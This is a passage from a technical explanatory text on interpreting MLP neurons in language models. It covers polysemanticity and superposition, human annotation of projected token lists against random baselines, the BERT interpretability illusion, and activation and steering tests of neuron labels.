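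| 8 | **furious** 0.322 | crew 0.273 | dock 0.266 |
| 9 | deck 0.308 | **fury** 0.270 | mast 0.259 |
| 10 | **outrage** 0.294 | dock 0.266 | port 0.252 |

With equal weights, boat words and anger words alternate throughout the list. At b = 0.5, only two anger words remain, and a reader might dismiss them as noise. At b = 0.4, the list contains only boat words, because "angry" scores 0.232 and comes eleventh.

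The neuron still promotes anger, although no anger word is in its top ten. Anger accounts for a quarter of the output vector's squared length. At an activation of 5, the neuron raises the logit of "angry" by 1.16, which multiplies the word's weight in the softmax by about 3.2. The factor for "boat" is about 8.2.

The second group drops off the top-ten list when its best token scores less than the tenth token of the first group. Here that happens when b is less than 62% of a (0.36/0.58). This figure depends on how many tokens match the first concept well. Unmerged spelling variants of "boat" would push the anger words off the list sooner. A top-ten list with one clear theme is good evidence that the neuron carries that theme, but much weaker evidence that it carries nothing else.

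A word that matches both concepts can outrank the best words for either. For example, storms endanger boats, and angry people storm out of rooms. If "storm" had a match of 0.35 to each concept, it would score 0.49 and rank first when both weights are 0.7. At b = 0.4, it would still rank third and be the only word in the top ten related to anger.

If b is negative, the anger words move to the bottom of the list. A gated neuron could store two concepts this way, much like the two concepts stored in one number. A positive activation would promote the boat words, and a negative activation would promote the anger words. Neuron 16 in the Llama layer, with its forms of "wa" and "sub", might be such a case.

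When a neuron combines many concepts, its top tokens no longer form clear groups. If its output vector has length 1 and consists of n concepts in equal parts, at right angles to each other, each concept has a weight of 1/√n. A token with a match of 0.6 to one of them then scores 0.6/√n. For 36 concepts that is 0.1, about what the best token would score for a random vector in Llama-3.2-1B. Combining many concepts could therefore also produce a list like neuron 0's.

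### Which concepts have to share

The toy networks gave some concepts a dimension of their own, made others share and dropped the rest. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain this by treating dimensions as a limited resource. They define the capacity of concept i as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the concept itself. A concept at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, or one full dimension. Two concepts in opposite directions have 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and the five in a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. The total capacity of all concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions.

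Training lowers the loss by moving capacity to wherever it helps most. At the optimum, giving slightly more capacity to any concept that shares dimensions would reduce the loss at the same rate, λ. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these concepts to another would reduce the loss further. A concept gets a full dimension if even its last bit of capacity reduces the loss at a rate above λ, and no capacity if even the first bit would reduce it at a rate below λ.

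Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares. Each concept has an importance v, and all have the same kurtosis k, which is high for values that are usually zero and occasionally large. When k is above 3, the best allocation is

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with results below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. For k = 11, a concept with importance λ or more gets a full dimension, one with 0.6λ gets half, and one with 0.2λ or less gets nothing. If k is 3 or less, no concept shares.

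If a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and is positive as often as negative, k is 1 divided by the fraction of texts that contain it. A k of 11 means that one text in eleven contains the concept. For concepts present in one text in a thousand, the range in which they share dimensions extends from 0.002λ to λ. With concepts that rare, only the most important would have a dimension to themselves, and nearly all the others that the network stores would share.

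Many concepts in language are rarer than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of people with a modest public presence, whose names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens. The capacity analysis would predict clean neurons for common, useful concepts and mixed neurons for the rest. But the analysis assumes that concepts occur independently, and a language model's training is much messier than this network's.

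### Collisions and noise

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each concept to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. A network starts with random weights, so by chance each concept is linked more strongly to some neurons than to others. Training then strengthens the strongest link. If two concepts have their strongest links to the same neuron, that neuron can end up carrying both.

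They studied this in a network like the first toy model, with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty, called L1 regularisation, shrinks small weights to zero, so that each concept ends up on a single neuron. With m neurons, the chance that two particular concepts start with the same strongest neuron is 1/m. In half of these collisions their weights have opposite signs, ReLU removes the interference, and nothing pushes the concepts apart. In the other half the interference matters, and the concept with the larger weight keeps the neuron. For n concepts, the expected number of lasting collisions is

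$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

With 256 concepts, that comes to 64 expected collisions for 256 neurons and 4 for 4,096 neurons, and experiments in that range matched the formula. Having one neuron per concept is therefore far from enough to prevent polysemantic neurons. Bringing the expected number of collisions below one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

The experiment's main weakness is that no two concepts occurred in the same input. If they had, sharing a neuron would have caused errors, and training might have assigned them to different neurons. Never occurring together is more realistic for concepts such as Korean text and HTTP requests than for boats and harbours. So incidental polysemanticity, like superposition, should mostly combine concepts that rarely occur together.

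L1 regularisation affects the two causes differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, adding an L1 penalty to the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, the same kind of penalty pushes each concept onto a single neuron, which helps create the collisions. A training method that reduces one kind of polysemanticity could therefore increase the other.

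Noise is another possible cause. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step, makes it risky to keep a concept on a single neuron. Marshall and Kirchner argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) that this leads networks to store concepts redundantly, which makes neurons polysemantic (as described in the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). The backup copies have to share neurons with other concepts. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the activations can produce incidental polysemanticity.

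Concepts that are merely rotated relative to the neurons also produce polysemantic neurons, without any shortage, collision or noise.

### What researchers have found in language models

Researchers have a list of the concepts in the toy networks, but in a language model they have to choose which concepts to look for. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for its chosen concepts with sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations, and a sparse probe is limited to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept. If accuracy keeps rising as k grows, the concept is spread over several neurons.

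The study covered more than 100 concepts in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, summarises the study as finding that early layers represented many concepts in superposition, while middle layers had dedicated neurons for some high-level concepts. Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, though not for every concept.

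A successful probe with one neuron doesn't prove that the neuron responds to only one concept. Bricken and colleagues' neuron could detect Korean very well in a test set that left out the citations, dialogue and HTTP requests it also responds to. The evidence that concepts in early layers are spread across many neurons is less affected by this problem, because single neurons in those layers fail even on the texts chosen for the test.

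Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried to avoid choosing concepts in advance. For each of 924 units in BERT, they used activation maximisation, which starts with a random input vector and adjusts it step by step to make the unit fire as strongly as possible. On average, the best artificial input produced an activation of 42.5, while the best word in the vocabulary produced 1.3.

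The artificial inputs didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity with the closest word was 0.12, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit". For one unit in the last layer, the closest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". The inputs came close to particular words only when the researchers maximised 250 to 450 units together.

These results suggest that BERT spreads words over hundreds of units, but they are weak evidence about MLP neurons. The units were the 768 outputs of each layer, where there is much less reason to expect concepts to align with single coordinates. The artificial inputs also lay in a different part of the space from real words. A unit's response to vectors that no text could produce may be only weakly related to the concepts it carries in practice.

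Baeumel and colleagues also describe a 2021 study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which a neuron could seem to encode one concept in one dataset and an unrelated concept in another. We would expect this from a polysemantic neuron, but the apparent concepts could also come partly from the datasets. As Shi and colleagues point out, Bolukbasi and colleagues found coherent patterns for random directions about as often as for real neurons.

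Another measure is how many neurons different concepts share. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class in several datasets. For the two classes of IMDB, a collection of positive and negative film reviews, the selections overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But both classes are film reviews, so a neuron that responds to films in general would count as shared without carrying unrelated concepts.

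Recent work mostly treats the mismatch between neurons and concepts as expected. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares a polysemantic neuron to a two-dimensional projection that mixes several variables, because a single coordinate can cut across several meaningful directions. It suggests that rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions, much as the capacity analysis predicts. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much superposition, rotation and noise each contribute to polysemantic neurons in a trained model.

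A different kind of misalignment can also make a list look mixed. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models and measured the angle between each layer's output, multiplied by the unembedding matrix, and the final prediction. MLP outputs stayed at about 85° to the prediction, nearly unrelated to it, through most of the network and reached about 55° only at the end. Attention outputs were at 75° to 96° throughout.

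Oskin argues that this separation is useful because attention averages vectors from different positions, which would blur the predictions if those vectors pointed towards particular tokens. Turning the vectors 10° towards the prediction did 64 times as much damage as turning them 10° in a random direction, but the difference almost vanished when the averaging was removed. These results concern token directions and don't show whether concepts line up with neurons, but they help to explain why a neuron in the middle of a network can have an incoherent list whatever it represents.

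### Which mixtures need superposition

Of the five kinds of mixture, only the combination of unrelated concepts is a reason to invoke superposition, and even that combination can have other explanations.

| Mixture | What is enough to produce it | Does the neuron need superposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | One word whose tokens have similar vectors | No |
| Fragments | One word or string pattern that the tokenizer splits | No |
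| Translations | One concept shared across languages | No |
| Homographs | One sense of a word, or the word in every sense | No |
| Unrelated concepts | Superposition, rotation, an early collision or redundancy | Not necessarily |

Homographs are a partial exception because the vector for a token such as "bank" is a sum of its senses, though this sum is in the token's vector rather than in the neuron.

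Training the same model again from different random weights could help show why unrelated concepts share a neuron. Accidental pairings should differ each time. If the same two concepts kept sharing a neuron, the way they occur in the training text would explain it better than chance. In the toy networks, which concepts shared a direction depended strongly on which ones occurred together, so superposition can produce the same pairings repeatedly. A single token list can't provide this evidence, because boats and anger would appear together on it whichever process paired them.

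## How do human annotators decide what a list means?

If a neuron promotes words about boats and words about anger, one annotator might label it "boats", another might label it "storms", and others might give it two labels or none. Researchers who label many neurons therefore give their annotators rules, such as how many items must share a pattern before it counts. Two studies led by the computer scientist Mor Geva used such rules, one for activating examples and the other for projected token lists.

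### Three of 25 texts

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They measured each neuron's activation after every word in the training text and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 texts. One text could have several patterns. The students classed each pattern as shallow, such as the same last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

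The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic patterns were more common after that.

The patterns recorded for one neuron can be related, so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean 3.6 unrelated concepts. For one neuron in layer 6, the annotator recorded both a military topic and texts ending in "base" or "bases", which together describe military bases. In the study's one complete annotation, for a neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 texts end with the word "press", and the annotator marked four texts as related to news. The word means journalists in "Groening told the press" and pushing a button in "The player is able to press", so this neuron seems to respond to the word in any sense.

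The annotation is also uneven. The annotator marked "Groening told the press" as news-related, but not a text in which a studio's staff talk to the "gaming press". Eleven of the texts contain a form of "game" or "player", a pattern the annotator didn't record. This pattern could be a second theme or reflect how much of Wikipedia is about games and sport. Random texts from the same source would help to settle this, but the annotation didn't include any as a control. Only one student annotated each neuron, so there is no measure of how often two would agree.

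Geva and colleagues reasoned that three of 25 random texts would be unlikely to share a pattern. This is true if the pattern is rare and chosen in advance. If 1% of texts contain it, the chance that at least three of 25 random texts do is about 0.2%. But annotators look for any pattern they can find. If they could recognise 1,000 patterns that are each this common, on average about two of them would appear in at least three of the 25 texts. A pattern found in 10% of texts would do so 46% of the time.

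### Four of 30 tokens

In the 2022 study, Geva and colleagues applied similar rules to projected token lists. They sampled ten neurons per layer from the same Wikipedia model (WikiLM) and from GPT-2, 160 and 120 neurons in total. Annotators read each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens and recorded every pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. They classed each pattern as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with a third class for names in WikiLM because its vocabulary contains many names. The instructions give words starting with "dis-" as an example of a syntactic pattern, so that class also includes string patterns.

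The annotators assigned 55.1% of WikiLM's tokens and 37% of GPT-2's to a pattern, so about 11 of the 30 tokens in an average GPT-2 list belonged to one. They found an average of 1.5 patterns per neuron in WikiLM and 1.1 in GPT-2.

WikiLM thus averages 3.6 patterns per neuron under one set of rules and 1.5 under the other. Some of the difference may be real, since the two lists describe different sides of a neuron. But the rules also affect the averages. Annotators can notice more in a sentence than in a single word, and the threshold for texts was lower, so neither average directly counts a neuron's concepts.

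As written, the four-token rule also counts spelling variants separately. The four forms of "coming" on neuron 6's list would therefore satisfy the rule without any other token, although they are little more than one observation.

Annotators took 8.5 minutes per list on average. At that rate, annotating all 131,072 MLP neurons in Llama-3.2-1B would take about 18,600 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. This is one reason researchers now often use automated labellers.

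### The "front" and "before" list

Geva and colleagues print one complete annotation, for the WikiLM neuron whose list mixes words about position with words about naming. WikiLM's vocabulary consists of whole words, many of them rare, so the researchers gave annotators a short definition of each word from the dictionary database WordNet or from Wikipedia. The annotator put 24 of the 30 words under "positions/directions" and three under "naming", and left three without a pattern. Some of the definitions were of little help:

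| Word | Definition supplied | Annotator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| prior | The head of a religious order | Positions/directions |
| leading | A strip of metal used in printing | Positions/directions |
| forward | A player in games such as basketball | Positions/directions |
| posterior | The part of the body that one sits on | Positions/directions |
| hind | A spotted fish | No pattern |
| Etymology | The history of a word | No pattern |
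| chin | Part of the lower jaw | No pattern |

The annotator evidently judged most words by their neighbours and ignored definitions that didn't fit. This was sensible because "prior", on a list with "before", "preceding" and "Past", almost certainly means "earlier" rather than the head of a monastery. The annotator should have judged "hind" the same way, because it also means "at the back", as in "hind legs", and the list contains "rear", "aft" and "posterior".

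Under the study's instructions, annotators should ignore a pattern that occurs in only three words, so the naming group ("Name", "name" and "surname") should not count. Adding "Etymology" would bring the group to four, but treating "Name" and "name" as one word would bring it back to three. Whether this neuron has one concept or two therefore depends on which tokens annotators include in the group and how they count them.

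An annotator could also divide the large group. Eight of its words can refer to order in time ("preceded", "Before", "before", "Past", "prior", "preceding", "Pre" and "Then"), which is enough for a separate pattern. Another annotator might notice that "anterior", "posterior", "upperparts", "hind" and "chin" can all describe an animal's body. Annotators who followed the same rules could therefore report anything from one to four patterns. A single group for place and time is still reasonable, because English uses "before" for both.

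### How high would a random vector score?

To judge whether a list means anything, annotators need to know what a meaningless vector would produce. A random direction gives a rough answer. If w is a random direction and u is a token's vector, both of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of w's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine between w and u is w's component along u. Because no direction is special, the cosine's square also averages 1/d and the cosine itself averages 0, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the cosine's exact distribution, which is nearly normal, and gives a standard deviation of 0.036 for 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's vectors.

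In a normal distribution, the probability of landing more than t standard deviations above the average is less than exp(−t²/2) for positive t. With V tokens, the expected number above that level is therefore less than V times as much. The largest cosine should lie near the point where this number falls to 1:

$$V e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2\ln V} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \cos_{max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}$$

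| Model | V | d | Largest cosine by this formula | More exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 0.168 | 0.153 |
| WikiLM | 267,744 | 1,024 | 0.156 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 0.107 | 0.098 |

The formula is slightly too high because exp(−t²/2) overstates the probability.

Scores also depend on the vectors' lengths, so neuron 0's top score of 0.080 can't be compared directly with 0.098. A better check is to compute how many standard deviations the top score is above the neuron's average score, and compare that with the 4.4 expected for a random vector in Llama-3.2-1B.

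Real models break several of the assumptions behind this estimate. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, describe how the columns of the unembedding matrix tend to share a shift away from zero, which earlier work traced to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Once this shift is subtracted, the columns point in all directions fairly evenly. Suppose each token has a cosine of 0.5 with the average token vector, and a neuron's output vector has a cosine of 0.3 with it. The shift alone then gives every token a cosine of about 0.15 with the neuron, as much as the best of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would reach by chance.

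The shift adds the same amount to every token's score, so it doesn't change an ordinary ranking. But it affects a ranking by absolute value, like the one behind the Llama lists, because it moves tokens at one end away from zero and tokens at the other end towards it. Subtracting the average vector from every token's vector before ranking removes the problem. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) does this before computing any cosine. It also reports that such shared directions vary widely in strength across the six models it tested, with GPT-OSS-120B's about 60 times as strong as the next strongest.

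Vectors for rare tokens tend to cluster whatever the tokens mean, as those for glitch tokens do, according to *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024). *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds that tokens GPT-2 is unlikely to generate tend to have longer vectors. Even a random vector's list can therefore contain a group of obscure tokens.

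### Lists from random vectors

Since the formula is only a rough guide, Geva and colleagues also made lists from ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real output vectors. For another comparison, they projected the complete outputs of MLP layers.

| Vectors projected | Tokens assigned to a pattern in GPT-2 | Tokens assigned to a pattern in WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
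| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete MLP outputs, without patterns of punctuation and common function words | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Real neurons clearly have more coherent lists than random vectors do, but the random lists still averaged about half a pattern each.

The types of pattern are more informative than the totals. None of the patterns in WikiLM's random lists were semantic or syntactic, so they must all have been names. A common category such as names will often pass the threshold by luck. If names made up only a tenth of the vocabulary, about 35% of random lists would contain at least four names.

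In GPT-2, annotators assigned 24.9% of the tokens in real lists to semantic patterns, compared with 4% in random lists. They assigned about 12% to syntactic patterns in both. A semantic pattern in a GPT-2 list is therefore fairly good evidence of a concept, while an ordinary syntactic pattern is weak evidence. An unusually strong syntactic pattern can still be convincing, as in neuron 8's list, where all five top tokens end in -s.

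However, ten random vectors are a small control. They supply only 300 tokens, so the 4% is 12 tokens, or at most three patterns. The random vectors also lack any relationships between coordinates that the real vectors share. Summing real output vectors with random weights would preserve these relationships and make a stricter control.

The complete MLP outputs were no more coherent than random vectors once the researchers excluded punctuation and function words. Geva and colleagues had found that a typical text activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a WikiLM layer, so the layer's output combines hundreds of neurons. The incoherence fits the earlier calculation that a vector that combines many concepts equally can produce a list that looks like noise.

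### Missed concepts and imagined ones

Geva and colleagues believe that their annotators missed concepts. The annotators had to interpret homonyms, rare words and fragments without context, and some patterns require special knowledge. Few people would notice that a list of place names consists of European villages near rivers, or that words such as "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, which occur mainly in negative sentences and questions.

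A limit of 30 tokens also hides weaker concepts, so an average of 1.1 patterns per neuron in GPT-2 is not evidence that most of its neurons have only one concept.

Ambiguous tokens can also lead annotators to see patterns that aren't there. Suppose a theme matches 1% of word meanings. If every token had one meaning, the probability that at least four of 30 random tokens fit the theme would be about 0.02%. If every token had three unrelated meanings and the annotator could choose whichever fitted best, about 3% of tokens would match, and the probability would be 1.2%. Reading "prior" as "earlier" is safe because many unambiguous words on the list support it, but a group is much less convincing if every member fits only when the annotator chooses a convenient meaning.

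People can find patterns in almost anything, so it helps to show them material that shouldn't have any. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators examine the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and, as controls, the top ten for 33 random directions and 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that score highly in a random direction may really be similar, because the model gives similar sentences similar vectors. If they look as coherent as a neuron's, the neuron doesn't stand out from random directions. Any patterns in the randomly chosen sentences, however, come from chance or from the annotator.

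The equivalent of the randomly chosen sentences for token lists would be 30 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Mixing such lists with real ones, without telling annotators which is which, would show how readily annotators find patterns in random tokens.

### Selecting only the clearest neurons

Some studies need reliable labels for a few neurons more than they need a label for every neuron. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether methods for making a model forget a topic really remove the knowledge. They searched Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which each have 352,256 candidate output vectors, for "concept vectors", those whose token lists show a clear concept.

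The researchers began by ranking the vectors in each layer by their average score over the whole vocabulary and discarding 30% of them. GPT-4 then read the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector and scored it from 0 to 1 for how clearly the tokens expressed a concept. The 2024 version of the study, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, includes the prompt, which calls for strict scoring and a specialised topic, and gives the cut-off as 0.85. They reviewed the vectors that passed and kept those with a concrete, specific concept, leaving 130 in Llama and 245 in OLMo.

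Finally, they added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model questions about that vector's concept and about five others. They kept a vector only if the noise changed the answers about its own concept much more than the other answers. This removed 19.2% of the vectors in Llama and 26.5% of those in OLMo, even though GPT-4 and the researchers had both found those vectors' lists clear.

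The 285 remaining concept vectors are about one in 2,500 candidates. The criteria exclude general vocabulary and grammar, so the other vectors aren't necessarily polysemantic. A neuron like neuron 6, whose top tokens are forms of "coming", would be rejected no matter how clean its list was.

The first filter may also have removed some good candidates. Hong and colleagues treat a vector's average score as a sign of how strongly it promotes a specific concept. But Stollenwerk and colleagues state that the average score equals the vector's dot product with the average token vector. The score therefore mostly measures how closely the vector aligns with the shift that all tokens share. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, raising the scores of 200 related tokens by 0.3 each would raise the average by only about 0.002.

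A longer list helps annotators interpret word fragments. The Harry Potter vector in Llama promotes "Harry, Pot, Hog, Row, Vol, Ministry, Sort, Herm, wand". Several of these tokens mean little alone, but the rest of the list makes it clear that they are the beginnings of "Potter", "Hogwarts", "Rowling", "Voldemort" and "Hermione".

Even the selected vectors may represent more than one concept, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The tokens they list for Netflix include "fli", "Prime" and "watch", but also "ostream", "buffer" and "library". "Ostream" is a C++ term, and the other two are also common in programming. The vector may represent both video streaming and streams in programming. Questions about Netflix and five other topics would reveal this only if one of those topics was programming.

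### Choosing a label

Once annotators have found the groups in a list, they have four options.

| Choice | Example | When the list supports it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow label | "The word *coming*" for neuron 6 | Nearly all the tokens are forms of one word | Missing a broader concept whose other words rank lower |
| An umbrella label | "Position in space or time" for the WikiLM neuron | Many different words share a theme that few random tokens would fit | Choosing a label so broad that it fits almost any list |
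| Several labels | "Boats" and "anger" | Each group passes the threshold after merging variants | Splitting one concept into its parts |
| No label | Neuron 0 | No group stands out from those in random lists | Treating a concept that the list doesn't show as absent |

Annotators should judge an umbrella label by comparing how many tokens on the list it fits with how many it would fit by chance. If 40% of a vocabulary were nouns, a random list of 30 tokens would contain about 12, so "nouns" would explain little about a list with 15. "Position in space or time" fits 24 of the WikiLM neuron's 30 words and would fit only a small part of the vocabulary, so it explains much more.

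Choosing between one umbrella label and several separate ones is harder, because people can usually think of something that connects two groups. If an annotator thinks "storms" connects boats and anger, they can check whether "thunder", "wind" and "rain" also score highly, as they should if the neuron represents storms. The projection scores every token in the vocabulary, so the annotator can look these words up even if they are far below the top 30. If they score no higher than random tokens, "boats" and "anger" are better as separate labels.

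Recording how much of the list each label covers also helps. For the WikiLM neuron, an annotator could write "position in space or time (24 of 30), possibly naming (3 of 30)". This includes the doubtful group without giving it equal weight. For neuron 0, "no pattern found" is more accurate than "no concept" or "polysemantic", because projection assumes that a model's intermediate vectors share a space with the output vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the method's main limitation.

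## How can a label be tested against what the neuron does?

An annotator can find a clear pattern in a neuron's activating examples and still choose the wrong label, because the pattern may depend on the texts used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched three collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a unit they call neuron 221. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what particular songs mean. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the label it suggested.

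### The BERT illusion

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, drawn from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they kept the final vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of that vector, not MLP neurons.

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences, including the control sets from random directions and random selections. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was random. A pattern counted only if it covered at least three of the ten sentences.

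| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Randomly chosen sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were also about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. These percentages are rough because there were only 25 sets for neurons.

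Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its vector, so the most extreme sentences in any direction differ between collections. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences in two collections, the activation ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. Pooling the collections would therefore hide some of the patterns.

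Another cause is that similar sentences have similar vectors, so even a random direction can have coherent top sentences. The third cause is that annotators differ in how many patterns they record, from 0.56 per set for the least productive to 1.6 for the most productive.

However, some of the neurons' links to words were real. For 915 tokens, the researchers checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent across five bands of increasing activation. In a single collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends found in one collection didn't appear in all the others.

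These results don't transfer directly to MLP neurons. Still, a label based on one collection of texts is a hypothesis, whether a pattern changes because of the texts or because the neuron is polysemantic. Researchers should check the label on texts they didn't use to choose it.

### What triggers a neuron and what it promotes

A projected token list avoids this illusion because it doesn't depend on any texts, but it shows which tokens a neuron promotes, not what activates the neuron.

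In their 2020 study of WikiLM, Geva and colleagues took the text that most strongly activated each of the 65,536 neurons and checked whether its next word was the top token on the neuron's projected list. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the later layers, the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, thousands of times the 0.0004% expected by chance.

This measure is strict, because a neuron that promotes "jail" counts as a mismatch if its top text continues with "prison". Geva and colleagues also examined the 100 neurons with the most confident top tokens, 97 of them in the last six layers, using 50 activating texts for each. For 46 of these neurons, at least one text continued with the top token. This happened in 34 of the 50 texts for a neuron that promotes "each", but in only two for one that promotes "jail". In the lower layers, the projection itself may cause the mismatches.

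The text that activates a neuron and the tokens it promotes can also differ but still be related. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war. (The paper uses "feature" for MLP neurons as well as SAE features.) Neither "business" nor "war" alone would describe both its input and its output well, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The study's blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives another example, an SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year", as in "election year".

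To see how often this happens, the researchers compared two labels for each of 100 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, one based on activating examples and the other on projected tokens.

| Relation between the labels | Share | Label from activating examples | Label from projected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling | Genres of storytelling |
| Composition: different aspects that fit together | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
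| Abstraction: the tokens show a broader concept | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% | Notable locations, organisations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

They considered only labels that had passed their tests for both sides, so the shares may not hold for other features. Even the "different" example may be a smaller mismatch than it seems. A third label for that feature, based on the tokens that steering affected most, includes the word "general". If the feature promotes "general" as part of names and titles, such as "General Motors" or "attorney general", the label "generalisation" came from reading an ambiguous token in the wrong sense.

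Liu and Deng (2026) report in *Beyond Activation Patterns* that only about a quarter of the SAE features they studied in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 directly predict output tokens. A list of promoted words would be a poor basis for labeling the other features, or neurons that act through later layers.

### Testing both sides of a label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a label's account of the input and the output separately.

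In the activation test, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the neuron and five unrelated ones that shouldn't. For neuron 6, labelled "the word *coming*", one of the first five might be "The train is coming". The researchers run all ten sentences through the model that contains the neuron and record the neuron's highest activation in each. The label passes if the average is higher for the first five than for the other five.

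That test is easy to pass. An unrelated label would pass about half the time for an MLP neuron. A label can also pass when only one of its five sentences activates the neuron. For example, activations of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 average 2, which is enough if the unrelated sentences average 0.3. Avrahamy and colleagues use a stricter version with 40 sentences of each kind and require a statistically significant difference. Their random baseline still passed 17% to 25% of the time.

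The steering test has more steps:

1. The researchers give the model three open-ended beginnings: "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:".
2. They hold the neuron at a fixed activation while the model writes up to 25 tokens, and repeat this with four activations, two positive and two negative. This produces 12 texts.
3. They produce 12 texts in the same way for each of two randomly chosen neurons.
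4. A language model reads the label and all three sets, and has to pick the set that matches the label. The label passes if it picks the right one, which would happen a third of the time by guessing.

Steering must be strong enough to change the text but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. The researchers set the strength by how much steering changed the model's predicted probabilities, measured by KL divergence, and aimed for values of 0.25 and 0.5. Raising a group of words from 1% to 14% of the total probability gives a value of roughly 0.25. At a value of 1, steering with a feature for buying and selling made the model write "purchase" over and over.

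Half of the texts may have nothing to do with the label, because half of the activations are negative. Positive steering of a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions" produced texts about epidemics, crises and a barn full of worms, while negative steering produced texts about films and software. Including both signs makes sense for a gated neuron, which can act in both directions, but the judge has to find the theme among unrelated texts.

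A language model seems to be a reasonable judge for this task. Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave three graduate students the same choices for 100 features, and the model did better than the students.

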